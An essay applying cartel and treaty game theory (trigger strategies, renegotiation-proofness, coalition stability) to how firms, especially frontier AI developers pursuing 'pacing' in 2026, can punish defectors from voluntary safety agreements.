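# Punishing firms that break or undercut voluntary industry safety agreements

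## What these agreements are and why firms break them

Competing firms sometimes agree to restrain themselves for the sake of safety, for example by running tests that no law requires, keeping a dangerous product off the market, or developing a technology more slowly than they could. Keeping such an agreement costs money, and a firm that breaks it can take business from firms that keep it. Economists see the same problem in price cartels, where rivals agree to keep prices high but each would profit by quietly selling for less. Whether a safety agreement lasts depends largely on how the firms that keep it can punish one that doesn't, and on how much they lose by doing so.

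The companies that build the most capable AI systems ran into this problem in 2026. In July more than a thousand of their employees signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that AI progress might soon outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The signers wrote that each company is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down on its own, and they asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing down together. By September the companies themselves had taken up the idea. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes nine hours on one Saturday in which the four biggest AI developers all endorsed a slower pace.

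The industry calls this pacing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) used the word to mean that companies take enough time to make their models safe, and let outside evaluators confirm that they are safe, without halting technical progress altogether.

In theory any of these companies could have slowed down that same week. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, listed the obstacles as competition at home and abroad, the pursuit of profit, and a White House that did not want the country to lose its lead over China. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, wrote that for every week one company holds back, its rivals can release a better model and win over customers, investors and the best researchers. Anthropic put off training its next model by at least six weeks in November, and The Business Times, in *‘Beyond our control’*,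 quoted Amodei calling that "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Firms did sometimes slow down alone for weeks at a time, but their more ambitious proposals depended on the others doing the same, or on a law that would make them.

### Defectors and outsiders

An industry safety agreement is a promise among competing firms to take costly precautions or limit their activities for safety, where no law requires it. The accord that leading AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026 is a loose example. The companies promised to "self-police", but VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *AI leaders beg*, saw no real enforcement by the start of December.

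A pledge that a firm makes by itself falls outside the definition, since nobody has promised anything in return, but the boundary between pledges and agreements can be unclear. In September, Anthropic committed on its own to admitting embedded evaluators, who are outside inspectors with access like an employee's, and OpenAI then made the same commitment. The two firms had no contract with each other, but each could guess that dropping the practice would make it easier for the other to drop it too.

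Two kinds of firm can undo an agreement. Defectors sign it and then break it, while outsiders are competitors that never signed. Both kinds can undercut the members, which means taking customers or a technical lead from them by not holding back as they do.

A member's options for responding to lost customers depend on whether a defector or an outsider is taking them. A defector has broken its word and usually has some reason to hide it. It also still enjoys whatever the members share, and they can take that away. An outsider has broken no promise, can race in the open, and may not want anything the members have.

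American AI companies see Chinese developers this way. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* argues that if the United States paused and China did not, the danger to humanity might not shrink at all. It would come instead from Chinese models, which would catch up with the American ones and eventually pass them.

In a passage quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, Amodei called regulation of all leading American companies the most effective method of pacing because it covers those that would not cooperate voluntarily. Such regulation would deal with domestic holdouts by replacing the voluntary agreement with law, but it would not affect foreign firms outside the agreement.

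### The temptation in numbers

A small example shows why firms break these agreements even when all of them want the agreement to hold. Two firms, A and B, sell to the same customers, and we count the profit each makes in a period. A period is the time one firm takes to notice what the other has done and respond, perhaps a few months. The profit figures are invented, and only their order matters for the argument.

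| | B holds back | B breaks away |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A earns 10, B earns 10 | A earns 2, B earns 15 |
| **A breaks away** | A earns 15, B earns 2 | A earns 4, B earns 4 |

If A expects B to keep the promise, A can earn 10 by keeping it too or 15 by breaking it, because it would win customers that B can't compete for while holding back. If A expects B to break the promise, A can earn 2 by keeping it or 4 by breaking it. A therefore earns more by breaking the promise, whatever it expects B to do. The same is true for B, so both break it and earn 4 each, when they could have earned 10 each by keeping it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios applied the term to the AI companies' position in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

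Signing the agreement does not change these figures, but A may decide to comply if it expects B to respond in later periods. If B answers a breach by racing too, from the next period on, A earns 15 once and 4 in each period after that, instead of 10 every period. Whether gaining 5 now is worth losing 6 in each later period depends on how much A values future profit relative to present profit.

In the example, A may break the agreement because it wants the 15 or because it fears being left with the 2, and these motives are easy to confuse. If breaking away alone brought only 9, A would no longer have the first motive. It would then break the agreement only if it feared that B would.

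Much of what AI leaders and staff said in 2026 sounds like this milder game, in which each firm would slow down if it were sure the others would too. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, commented on *Pacing the Frontier* that he signed partly because the statement helps establish common knowledge that coordination may be necessary. Firms that are willing to slow down but afraid that others won't lack this common knowledge. Embedded evaluators would also help by reassuring each firm about the others, and Amodei called such evaluators the key step for making any pacing commitment verifiable.

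If the temptation is really 15, though, reassurance alone does not remove it. A firm gains 5 by breaking away if it is certain its rival is holding back, and 2 if it expects the rival to break too. Public statements cannot settle which game the companies are in, because a firm that meant to cheat would praise mutual restraint just as much. Their commercial conduct is better evidence, and it suggests at least some temptation. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observed that Amodei was very concerned about the dangers of AI but not concerned enough to delay Anthropic's public share sale, which went ahead in November.

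### What the other firms can do about it

The firms that are still keeping an agreement have roughly five ways to punish one that is not.

- They can match the breaker, by dropping the same precaution or rejoining the race. Every firm pays for this, and so do the people whom the precaution protected.
- They can start a price war, selling so cheaply that the breaker's new customers bring it little profit. The firms that cut their prices pay in lost revenue, while customers gain for as long as it lasts.
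- They can exclude the breaker from something the members share, such as accident reports, a common insurance fund, supplies or a seal of approval. The breaker pays most, though the members lose whatever it used to contribute.
- They can expose the breach in public and leave customers, job applicants and journalists to react. The breaker pays if these people care, and the accuser risks a lawsuit and a hard look at its own record.
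- They can turn to an outside body: a large buyer that takes its orders elsewhere, an insurer that raises the premium, a court, or a regulator. That body bears the cost of investigating, and the members bear some of it too if they fund the body or have to obey the same rules.

Matching and price wars are competitive punishments because they hurt the target through the market. They work on outsiders as well as defectors. Exclusion requires a benefit that members share and can deny to others, which economists call a club good. It has little effect on an outsider that never wanted the benefit.

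Matching is the easiest threat to believe. Once B has broken away, A earns 2 by holding back and 4 by matching, so A would want to match even if it had never threatened to. A threat is credible if the firm making it would still want to carry it out when the time came. If A instead threatens a price war that would push both firms down to 1, B may well doubt the threat, because A could earn 4 by matching. A might still start the war if a short one would bring B back to the agreement, where each firm earns 10.

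When an agreement has more than two members, each loyal firm would prefer that another fight the price war or bring the lawsuit. Keeping the agreement while leaving others to pay for punishing violators is called second-order free riding, and it can make an agreement fail even if many of its members are honest.

AI companies had already put one form of matching in writing. In 2025, as Rodriguez reported, OpenAI changed its safety framework to say that it might relax its own requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable ones. A rival could read the clause as a warning or as OpenAI giving itself permission to relax. The clause does not deter a rival that doesn't mind OpenAI racing.

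Exposure punishes a firm only if people act on what they learn. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, claimed that they do. He asks recruits who chose Anthropic for some safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he wrote that after a few do so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He sometimes sees a similar effect with customers. If he is right, the breaker really gets less than 15. But his evidence is his own experience of hiring, and he runs a company that profits from a reputation for safety. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, liked the tactic but pointed out that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic have a reason to name such a practice whether or not it influenced them, so the other companies may misjudge how much it matters.

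Detecting a breach is necessary for punishing it, but not sufficient. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf replied that bank supervisors have an effect only because serious government penalties back them up. thezvi made a similar complaint about proposed tests and audits of AI models. He thought they were worth having but lacked "teeth", and added that the companies were not giving evaluators quite the access they had promised. If an inspector reports a breach to firms that will do nothing about it, the figures in the table do not change.

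### How far the comparison with price cartels goes

A price cartel fits the same table if 10 is each firm's profit at the agreed high price, 15 is the profit of a firm that secretly undersells the other, and 4 is each firm's profit under ordinary competition. Cartel members also have to enforce their agreement themselves, because price-fixing is illegal in most countries today and a member cannot sue another for selling too cheaply. Firms in a voluntary safety agreement are in a similar position unless they have written it as a binding contract, so economists' work on cartels is useful here.

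The comparison with price cartels weakens when we consider who benefits. A price cartel benefits its members at their customers' expense, so customers gain from lower prices when it collapses. A safety agreement is meant to protect third parties who may have no dealings with the firms, such as the neighbours of a chemical plant or the owners of a computer network that a badly controlled AI system might attack. These third parties are worse off if the agreement collapses.

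When cartel members punish a cheat by cutting their own prices, the public benefits, but when firms in a safety agreement punish one by cutting their own precautions, they add to the harm they had agreed to prevent. They could avoid this by starting a price war while keeping their precautions in place, but that costs them more and is a less credible threat.

Cartel members also profit from holding back almost by definition, since the purpose of a cartel is to raise prices. Firms in a safety agreement may or may not profit from holding back. The example gives each firm 10 for joint restraint and 4 for a joint race, which is plausible if racing mainly adds expense and neither firm gets ahead. If customers paid so well for faster progress that a joint race brought each firm 12, no firm would sign for the sake of profit. The threat to match a defector would not deter anyone either, because the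 defector would earn more after being matched than it did under the agreement. Such an agreement would have to depend on conscience, fear of an accident, or law.

Breaches of a safety agreement can also be harder for rivals to detect than cheating in a cartel. Cartels struggle with secret discounts, but these eventually show up as lost sales for the other members, whereas a skipped safety test may go unnoticed until something goes wrong.

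Customers can also lose from a safety agreement, through slower improvement and less choice. While calling for shared limits, OpenAI acknowledged in *People must remain in control of the future* that competition drives progress, gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. Critics go further and say that pacing is a cartel that uses safety as its excuse. The American Conservative called it a boon to established firms like Anthropic, because new companies could not afford to comply. VandeHei and Allen reported that David Sacks, co-chair of the US president's council on science and technology, made a similar charge of "regulatory capture".

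Both objections concern rules that the government would impose on everyone. A voluntary agreement puts no such costs on a newcomer that declines to sign, and may even help it, since the members have accepted limits that the newcomer has not. The objections have more force once the members begin to exclude other firms. If the members control something that a newcomer needs in order to compete, such as insurance, chips or a certificate that buyers insist on, they can withhold it to keep out a careful rival as easily as to punish a careless one.

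## Theory: when the threat of punishment keeps members in line

In the example of firms A and B, both break the agreement because neither expects to be punished later. But firms in the same industry usually meet again, so each can base its own compliance on what the other did last time. The simplest way to do this is a trigger strategy, in which a firm keeps the agreement until someone breaks it, then stops cooperating for a set time or permanently. *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames* (Friedman, 1971) is the classic analysis of the permanent version, in which firms go back to ordinary competition and stay there.

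### How patient the firms must be

Suppose B holds back as long as A does, and races forever once A stops. A can then get a payoff of 10 in every period, or 15 once and 4 in every period after that.

Which stream is worth more to A depends on its discount factor, written δ, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much it values later profit. A profit of 1 next period is worth δ to the firm today, a profit of 1 in two periods is worth δ², and so on. An endless stream of 1 per period, starting today, adds up to 1/(1 − δ). A therefore keeps its promise if

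10/(1 − δ) ≥ 15 + 4δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) gives 10 ≥ 15 − 11δ, so δ must be at least 5/11, or about 0.45. A cheating firm gains 5 once and loses 6 in each later period. Whatever figures are in the table, the threshold is the gain divided by the sum of the gain and the per-period loss.

Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003), in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission, applied the same reasoning to prices. Two firms share a monopoly profit. If one slightly undercuts the other, it takes the whole profit for one period, and then a price war leaves both with none. They will keep to the agreed price only if their discount factor is at least 0.5. With n firms the minimum is 1 − 1/n, or 0.67 for three firms and 0.75 for four, because each extra member leaves the others with a smaller share to lose and gives a cheat more customers to take. A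 firm that skips a safety precaution will seldom capture a whole market overnight, so these numbers don't carry over to safety agreements, but adding members should still make such agreements harder to sustain.

Firms whose patience exceeds the threshold can sustain the agreement, but they may not reach it. If each firm expects the other to race, racing is its best reply, however patient it is. The folk theorem, which Fudenberg and Maskin proved in a strong form in 1986, states that sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any outcome that leaves each of them better off than the worst the others can force on it. These outcomes include both good and bad ones, and Ivaldi and colleagues concede that theory has little to offer on which one a given industry will reach. Public statements of willingness to slow down could affect which outcome firms reach, because they change what firms expect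 of one another.

### What raises the temptation

The basic calculation assumes that B responds one period after the breach. If B takes k periods to notice, A earns 15 in each of them before its profit falls to 4, and the condition becomes δᵏ ≥ 5/11. The table gives the threshold for two of these delays and two other changes to the example. It also gives each threshold as an interest rate R per period, using δ = 1/(1 + R) for a firm that can borrow and lend at that rate.

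| Change to the example | Lowest discount factor that keeps A loyal | Highest interest rate per period |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.45 | 120% |
| A cheats for two periods before B responds | 0.67 | 48% |
| A cheats for four periods before B responds | 0.82 | 22% |
| A boom doubles this period's profits | 0.63 | 60% |
| Breaking away pays 100 instead of 15 | 0.94 | 7% |

If a period lasts three months, a firm that pays 10% a year for its money has a discount factor of about 0.98, which is high enough for every row. Ordinary impatience therefore rarely breaks an agreement. A high payoff from breaking away combined with a slow response is more dangerous. If breaking away pays 100 in each of four periods before anyone responds, the firm keeps to the agreement only if its interest rate is below about 1.6% per quarter, so a firm paying 10% a year would cheat.

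The way an industry does business also delays punishment. Ivaldi and colleagues recount that the US government has bought vaccines in bulk to break up collusion among the makers. With fewer and larger contracts, each bidder had more to gain by undercutting its rivals, who had to wait longer to retaliate. Makers of a technology that advances through a few large product launches have a similar problem, because a firm that jumps ahead at one launch may face no effective response until a rival's next launch.

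The boom case in the table is based on a result by the economists Julio Rotemberg and Garth Saloner. When demand is unusually high, a firm gains more than usual by cheating, while the punishment comes later, when demand will probably be back to its average. In their model, firms respond by colluding less in good times, agreeing on a lower price. The equivalent in a safety agreement would be limits that loosen whenever the market surges. The public would hardly want this, since more people are using the product at those times. Ivaldi and colleagues show that if demand follows a predictable cycle, firms find it hardest to keep to an agreement as a recession begins, because sales are still high and the punishment will come when they are low.

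Steady growth, by contrast, makes an agreement easier to sustain. If profits grow by 10% each period, the later losses from a breach grow too, and the threshold in the example falls from 0.45 to 0.41. But growing markets also attract new firms, and those that don't sign can take away the profit that makes compliance worthwhile.

### A race that somebody wins

Firms can be punished later only if they are still competing. Suppose that in each period there is a probability ρ that one firm makes a breakthrough and drives the rest out of the market. Ivaldi and colleagues show that the firms then behave as if their discount factor were (1 − ρ)δ instead of δ. This holds whether a member or a newcomer makes the breakthrough, and for every future punishment, including a price war or the loss of shared insurance.

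For the firm with a quarterly discount factor of 0.98, the basic agreement holds as long as the chance that the race ends in any given quarter is no more than 53%. If breaking away yields 100, that limit falls to about 4%.

These figures probably overstate how stable the agreement is. In the model of Ivaldi and colleagues, each firm is equally likely to make the breakthrough, whether or not it has cheated. In a technology race, a firm that breaks the agreement expects a better chance of winning, which adds to its gain from the breach. If a head start raises A's chance of winning by one percentage point and the win is worth 1,000 to it today, the gain rises by 10, from 5 to 15, and the threshold rises from 0.45 to 0.71. If the win is worth 10,000, the threshold is 0.95. The discount factor compared with these thresholds already includes a reduction for the chance that the race ends.

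If firms care only about profit, a voluntary agreement with a fixed expiry date would fail at the start, unless its members thought they would probably renew it. Nobody can punish a breach in the final period, so both firms race then. Since they will race in the final period anyway, racing in the period before it brings no extra punishment, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier period, back to the first.

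### When nobody can tell who cheated

Firms often see only the results of their rivals' actions. In *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, Green and Porter (1984) asked how a cartel could police itself when a bad month could be due to either a rival's cheating or an unpredictable drop in demand.

In a simplified model by Jean Tirole, described by Ivaldi and colleagues, two firms sell at the monopoly price, and neither can see the other's price or sales. In some periods demand vanishes for both. A firm that sells nothing cannot tell whether demand has vanished or its rival has undercut it. If it always assumed that demand had vanished, its rival could undercut it every period without being punished. So whenever either firm sells nothing, the two fight a price war for a fixed number of periods and then return to the monopoly price.

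If the threatened price war is long enough, neither firm cheats. Every war that does occur then starts because demand fell by chance. Both firms may know this, but they have to fight anyway, because cheating would become profitable again if they excused each other whenever they believed bad luck was the cause. The war also has to be temporary, because demand will eventually vanish by chance, and a permanent war would then destroy the agreement even if neither firm had ever cheated. The best length is the shortest one that still deters cheating.

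How long the price war must last depends on how often false alarms occur. With a discount factor of 0.9, and demand vanishing in one period out of ten, a war of two periods is enough to deter cheating, and the firms spend about a sixth of their time at war. If demand vanishes in three periods out of ten, the war must last four periods, and the firms spend more than half their time at war. If the chance of demand vanishing is above about 44%, no war is long enough to deter cheating. Economists later tested the model on an American railway cartel of the 1880s.

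Members of a safety agreement can also mistake innocent events for cheating. A chemical plant may leak because its owner skimped on maintenance or because a well-maintained valve failed. An AI company's model may improve faster than its rivals expected because the company broke a limit on training or because its researchers found a better method. If members punish by dropping their own precautions, the public bears the risk even when nobody cheated. Where evidence of cheating is poor, this is a strong reason to choose a punishment that leaves the precautions in place.

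There is also reason to pay for better evidence of cheating. Ivaldi and colleagues point out that figures for each firm make a cheat easier to identify than industry totals do, and that even detailed figures help little if they arrive late. By that reasoning, an evaluator embedded in one company who reports findings to the others within weeks would help them respond sooner and with fewer false alarms, but one who reports only to the inspected company would do neither.

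However, inspection can't settle what counts as a breach. Ivaldi and colleagues ask whether a price cartel member's promise not to upset its competitors rules out quality improvements as well as price cuts, and whether a Christmas promotion breaks it. Companies that agree to slow the improvement of their most capable AI models would have to decide similar questions, such as whether a cheaper version of an existing model counts as an improvement. Until they do, an honest member can be punished for something it thought the agreement allowed.

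### Threats that a firm would carry out

Ivaldi and colleagues set two conditions for retaliation to work. The cheating firm must lose more from retaliation than it gains by cheating, and the retaliating firms must find it in their own interest to retaliate once the breach has happened. Game theorists call a set of plans a subgame-perfect equilibrium if no single firm would ever gain by departing from its own plan, including the parts that apply only after a firm has cheated.

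A permanent race meets the second condition, because a firm does better by matching a racing rival than by holding back alone. But the race may not hurt the cheating firm enough to deter it, and a firm will carry out a harsher punishment that also hurts itself only if it expects something in return.

In the 1980s the economist Dilip Abreu worked out how firms could return to cooperation after a breach, using a short penalty harsher than ordinary competition, followed by forgiveness. Suppose that after a breach both firms fight a price war that leaves each with 1 per period for two periods, and then go back to earning 10. If either firm fails to fight, the two periods start over. Suppose also that a firm can earn at most 2 in a period while its rival is fighting. At a discount factor of 0.4, a firm that cheats gains 5 and then loses 9 in each of the next two periods. Those losses are worth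 about 5.04 today, so cheating is unprofitable. Once the war has begun, fighting is worth about 4.07 to each firm and sitting out a period is worth about 3.63, so both fight. The agreement therefore holds at 0.4, where the threat of a permanent race would fail, and a breach lowers profits for two periods instead of permanently.

This holds only if the price war is worse for the cheat than an ordinary race. If a firm could always get 4 whatever its rivals did, no penalty could hurt it more than a permanent race, and 0.45 would be the best any scheme could achieve. Firms that can only match each other have no penalty harsher than that race.

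Abreu's punishment scheme also discourages second-order free riding, in which firms leave the punishing to others, because a firm that stays out of the price war prolongs it for everyone, including itself. This works only if the other firms can see who stayed out.

The strongest firm is usually the hardest to punish. Suppose two firms sell a product for which customers will pay up to 10, and it costs one firm 2 to make and the other 4. In a price war, the low-cost firm can charge just under 4 and still make a profit, while its rival makes none. If they share the market equally under the agreement, the high-cost firm keeps to it if its discount factor is at least 0.5, but the low-cost firm needs at least 0.67. In Ivaldi and colleagues' model, giving the low-cost firm more of the market makes the agreement easier to sustain, and in this case the best division gives both firms a threshold of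 0.57. If the same holds for technology, a company with a clear lead has the least to fear from a race, and the others may have to let it keep some of that lead to hold it to an agreement.

A firm's sincere concern about safety can also weaken its threats. If B races, matching it is worth 4 to A and holding back alone is worth 2. But if A's concern about accidents lowers the value of matching by 3, matching is worth only 1, and A would rather keep holding back. If B knows this, it can cheat with little fear of punishment. The problem is worse if a disaster would strike every firm, whoever caused it. A could still threaten to race for a short time to bring B back to the agreement, but that threat has the same weakness as a price war, since A would lose by carrying it out and would need to believe that B will return.

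### Whether the firms would rather forgive

Even a threat that no single firm would back out of may fail if the firms can talk. Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, asked what happens after one player has cheated and the plan calls for both to stop cooperating indefinitely. In the example of A and B, each firm would now earn 4 in every period. Either could suggest overlooking the breach and returning to 10 each. Both would gain, and they evidently believe cooperation can work, because they agreed to it in the first place. If A foresees this before it cheats, the threat of a permanent race does not deter it.

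The objection is a particular problem for safety agreements because signatories of a public safety pledge can openly negotiate an end to the punishment, whereas members of an illegal price cartel have to do so in secret. If the punishment is a race without precautions, the public also has good reason to want the firms to end it quickly.

Farrell and Maskin proposed a minimum test, which they called weak renegotiation-proofness. A plan fails if it contains two situations and both firms strictly prefer the same one, because whenever they reached the worse situation they would agree to move to the better one. The permanent race fails because both firms prefer the original agreement. Abreu's price war also fails, because both firms earn 1 during it and would rather go straight to forgiveness.

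A punishment that benefits the innocent firm can survive renegotiation. In Farrell and Maskin's solution to the prisoner's dilemma, the guilty player cooperates for a set time while the other does not, and then both return to the agreement. If the guilty player resists, the penalty starts again. In the example, A would hold back for two periods while B races, so that A earns 2 and B earns 15 per period. B has no reason to end the penalty early, because forgiving A would reduce B's profit to 10. A accepts the penalty if its discount factor is at least 0.5, since refusing would earn it only 4 for one period and it would still face the full penalty. At that discount factor, the threat of the penalty also deters the breach.

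Eric van Damme independently found the same kind of solution, and Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibrium*, generalized his observations into a theorem. According to their longer paper, his version sustains cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma at every discount factor at which ordinary threats would. *A Note on "Renegotiation in Repeated Games"* (2017) found and repaired a faulty step in the proof of the longer paper's main theorem, and the conditions under which such punishments work still hold.

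Other kinds of competition leave less room for penalties like this. When firms compete on price, the guilty firm can slightly undercut any price at which the innocent firm makes a profit, and take that profit for itself. Farrell and Maskin could solve this only by having the innocent firm vary its price at random. Even then, a fully collusive agreement between two firms could pass their test only if each received at least almost a third of the profit. When the firms choose quantities instead of prices, each needs more than a ninth. An agreement that gives one member very little may therefore be impossible to enforce on that member once the parties can renegotiate.

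In a safety agreement, this penalty also harms the public, because the innocent firm races while the guilty one holds back, and the protection it used to provide is lost. Having the guilty firm pay the innocent one would avoid this. *Renegotiation in Repeated Games with Side-Payments* (Baliga and Evans, 2000) shows that if players can pay each other, have enough wealth and are patient enough, some agreement passes a stricter version of the test, in which no other renegotiation-proof plan would suit both players better. In the example, with a discount factor of 0.9, a payment of 6 from A to B in the period after the breach would be worth 5.4 today, more than A's gain of 5. Both firms would keep their precautions throughout. Ivaldi and colleagues doubt that price cartels can arrange such transfers without an explicit agreement, but a safety agreement can be explicit. A would still have to prefer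 paying to walking away, which it might not if the breach had already given it a decisive lead.

Several theorists thought the objection went too far. Peter DeMarzo assumed that the original plan acts as a social norm, so any player can insist on returning to it at any time. Under that assumption, very patient players in a class of two-player games can sustain every outcome that gives each of them more than the worst payoff the other could force on them.

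Geir Asheim used a similar norm to explain why firms might refuse to forgive. Suppose firms A and B agree informally to skip the punishment after A has cheated. B can then cheat on that informal deal and demand a return to the official plan. B would go unpunished, because both firms had already departed from the official plan by skipping the punishment, and the plan has no penalty for simultaneous departures. A knows this, so it has reason to distrust the offer of forgiveness and accept its punishment.

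David Pearce used a different test, rejecting a plan only if the worst moment of some other self-enforcing plan was better for everyone than the worst moment of the original. He found that under this test, the loss from renegotiation disappears as players become very patient.

These replies show that firms could resist the urge to forgive, but not that they would. DeMarzo's and Asheim's versions require firms to treat the original terms as binding even when both sides would profit from ignoring them. Publishing the penalty in advance might help, because a firm that waived it would have to explain why. OpenAI's statement that it might relax its own requirements in response to a rival does not commit it to a penalty, because "might" leaves it free to do nothing.

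Nearly all of this work concerns two players. Farrell and Maskin doubted that their test suited larger groups, even though their results extend mathematically to three or more players, because some members could strike a deal among themselves. In a group of four companies, two of the three loyal ones could make peace with the defector while the third was still punishing it at a loss.

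## Theory: when outsiders undercut the members

In the examples so far, both firms had signed the agreement. Outsiders can do better than members because the members hold back, so a firm might earn more by staying out than by joining.

### How outsiders profit from restraint

Economists first studied this problem in price cartels. When some firms in an industry agree to sell less, the price rises for every firm. A firm outside the cartel sells at the higher price without cutting its own output, and will usually expand. Economists call this protection a price umbrella. *On the stability of collusive price leadership* (d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues, 1983) showed that an outsider always earns more than a member in a model where all firms have the same costs and outsiders take the cartel's price as given. The paper quotes the economist George Stigler's similar observation that the promoter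 of a merger can expect "almost every encouragement, in fact, except participation" from each firm.

A safety agreement can create a similar umbrella. If the members raise their prices to pay for extra tests, an outsider can charge slightly less and still earn more per sale than under ordinary competition. If the members release products more slowly, the outsider gains the customers who don't want to wait. It also benefits from any safety the members produce, such as a lower chance of an accident that would discredit the whole industry. How much it gains depends on how easily customers switch. In a cartel model where the firms' products differ, Posada found that outsiders do not necessarily get a free ride.

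Leakage is the movement of business or risky work to firms that did not sign. It helps outsiders and undoes some of the good that the members' restraint was meant to do. If the members refuse to build a dangerous product and its buyers go to an outsider, the members have lost the sales and the public is no safer. Environmental researchers suggest wide membership as a remedy. *Accounting for unintended consequences of resource policy* points to research suggesting that when many countries cooperated on protecting forests, less of the damage moved elsewhere.

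### Two tests of stability

Even if outsiders always earn more than members, a member may not gain by leaving. As d'Aspremont and colleagues pointed out, a firm's departure shrinks the cartel and lowers the price, so the firm would earn the profit of an outsider to a weaker cartel rather than the profit outsiders earn today.

They therefore proposed two tests. A cartel is internally stable if no member would earn more by leaving, after allowing for the fall in price. It is externally stable if no outsider would earn more by joining, after allowing for the rise. If a member of a cartel of k firms earns M(k) and an outsider earns O(k), the tests are

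O(k − 1) ≤ M(k) and M(k + 1) ≤ O(k).

A cartel is stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. With a finite number of identical firms, at least one stable cartel always exists. One can be found by starting with a single firm and adding another whenever an outsider would gain by joining. The process stops, at the latest when every firm is in, and the resulting cartel is stable. If the industry consists of countless tiny firms, though, no single departure affects the price, so every member gains by leaving and no cartel is stable.

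A stable cartel may achieve very little. d'Aspremont and colleagues gave an example with simple demand and cost curves, in which a stable cartel always has exactly three members if the industry has at least four firms. The table shows their example for ten firms, with each firm's profit under ordinary competition set at 100.

| Firms in the cartel | Each member's profit | Each outsider's profit |
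|---|---|---|
| 2 | 101.0 | 102.0 |
| 3 | 102.3 | 104.7 |
| 4 | 104.2 | 108.5 |
| 10 | 133.3 | none left outside |

A member of the three-firm cartel earns 102.3 and would earn 102.0 if it left, so it stays. An outsider earns 104.7 and would earn 104.2 as the fourth member, so it stays out. The cartel is therefore stable, but it raises its members' profits by only about 2%, whereas a cartel of all ten firms would raise them by a third.

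### Ten firms and a costly precaution

The same tests apply to safety. Suppose an industry has ten firms, and restraint by one firm lowers its own payoff by 1 but raises every firm's payoff, including its own, by 0.4. If only one firm restrains itself, it loses 0.6. If all ten do, each gains 4 − 1 = 3. The firms that sign an agreement decide together whether to restrain themselves, and they do so only if it leaves them better off than doing nothing.

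| Members | Each member's gain | Each outsider's gain |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 (they do not act) | 0 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| 9 | 2.6 | 3.6 |
| 10 | 3.0 | none left outside |

Two members would each pay 1 and receive 0.8, so they do nothing. Three would each receive 1.2, so they act. If one of the three left, the other two would stop and the firm that left would lose its net gain of 0.2, so none leaves. A fourth firm has no reason to join, because it earns 1.2 outside and would earn 0.6 inside. A four-firm agreement would lose a member for the same reason, since the other three would still act. Larger agreements shrink in the same way, so only a three-firm agreement is stable.

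*Enforcing 'Self-Enforcing' International Environmental Agreements* (McEvoy and Stranlund, 2006) gives the general rule for this model, applied to countries that share a pollutant. The stable size is the cost of restraint divided by the benefit, rounded up to a whole number. Here that ratio is 2.5, so the stable size is three.

The three members and seven outsiders together gain 9 of the 30 that full restraint would have brought. Every firm would also rather be an outsider than a member. The first firm to sign gains nothing until two more sign, and if each firm waits for the others, the agreement may never start.

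The rule also implies that agreements are smallest where they could do the most good. If each restraining firm gave each of the others 0.8 instead of 0.4, only two firms would sign, and the industry would gain 14 out of a possible 70. If each gave only 0.15, seven would sign, and the industry would gain 3.5 out of a possible 5. McEvoy and Stranlund trace this point to the economist Scott Barrett, who argued that countries cooperate most when they have the least to gain from it.

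Leakage could change the example. Suppose risky work moves so easily that, as long as one firm stays out, each restraining firm provides a benefit of only 0.08. Even nine members would then lose by restraining themselves, so restraint would make sense only if all ten firms signed. Some Americans see AI competition with China this way. Once all ten had signed, each would have a strong reason to stay, because a firm that left would end the agreement and lose the 3 it was earning. But a single firm that preferred to race would be enough to prevent the agreement.

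The tests also assume that a firm thinks only one step ahead. *On International Cooperation* (Harstad 2024), a survey of climate treaty models, notes that farsighted countries may cooperate because they worry that others will follow them out. If all ten firms reason this way, agreements of six and nine firms become stable, as well as the agreement of three. A member of a nine-firm agreement earns 2.6. If it left, two more firms would follow, and it would earn 2.4 outside the remaining six-firm agreement, so it stays. If all ten firms were members, one would still leave, because it knows the other nine would stay. This result requires every firm to predict a chain of departures correctly, which is hard when firms can't be sure how much the others value safety.

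### Broad treaties and deep treaties

Most of this theory comes from economists who study treaties. No court can force a government to sign a treaty, so the members have to enforce it themselves. Barrett's *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) uses two models of such treaties. In one, countries settle on membership and terms together. In the other, they meet repeatedly and can renegotiate punishments, a problem Farrell and Maskin had studied. In both models, Barrett found that treaties could do little to improve on what countries would do anyway. According to VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions*, he predicted that treaties would be either "broad but shallow", with many signatories who promise little, or "deep but narrow", with a few who promise a lot.

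The ten firms could only restrain themselves or not. A model in which members choose how much to do shows why deeper commitments limit membership. In Harstad's textbook case, the cost of cutting emissions rises with the square of the cut, and members choose the cut that is best for all of them together, so each new member makes everyone's cut deeper. In suitable units, each of four members gains 4.5, but a country that left would gain 6, because it would save the cost of its own cut while the other three continued to cut only slightly less than before. With three members, staying and leaving are both worth 2. So no more than three countries join, regardless of how many there are or how large the costs and benefits are.

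When a member leaves, the others punish it by doing less. But they also punish themselves, as *Self-enforcing regional vaccination agreements* notes of the same mechanism. In a safety agreement, this punishment would be a small-scale form of matching and would do the public the same harm.

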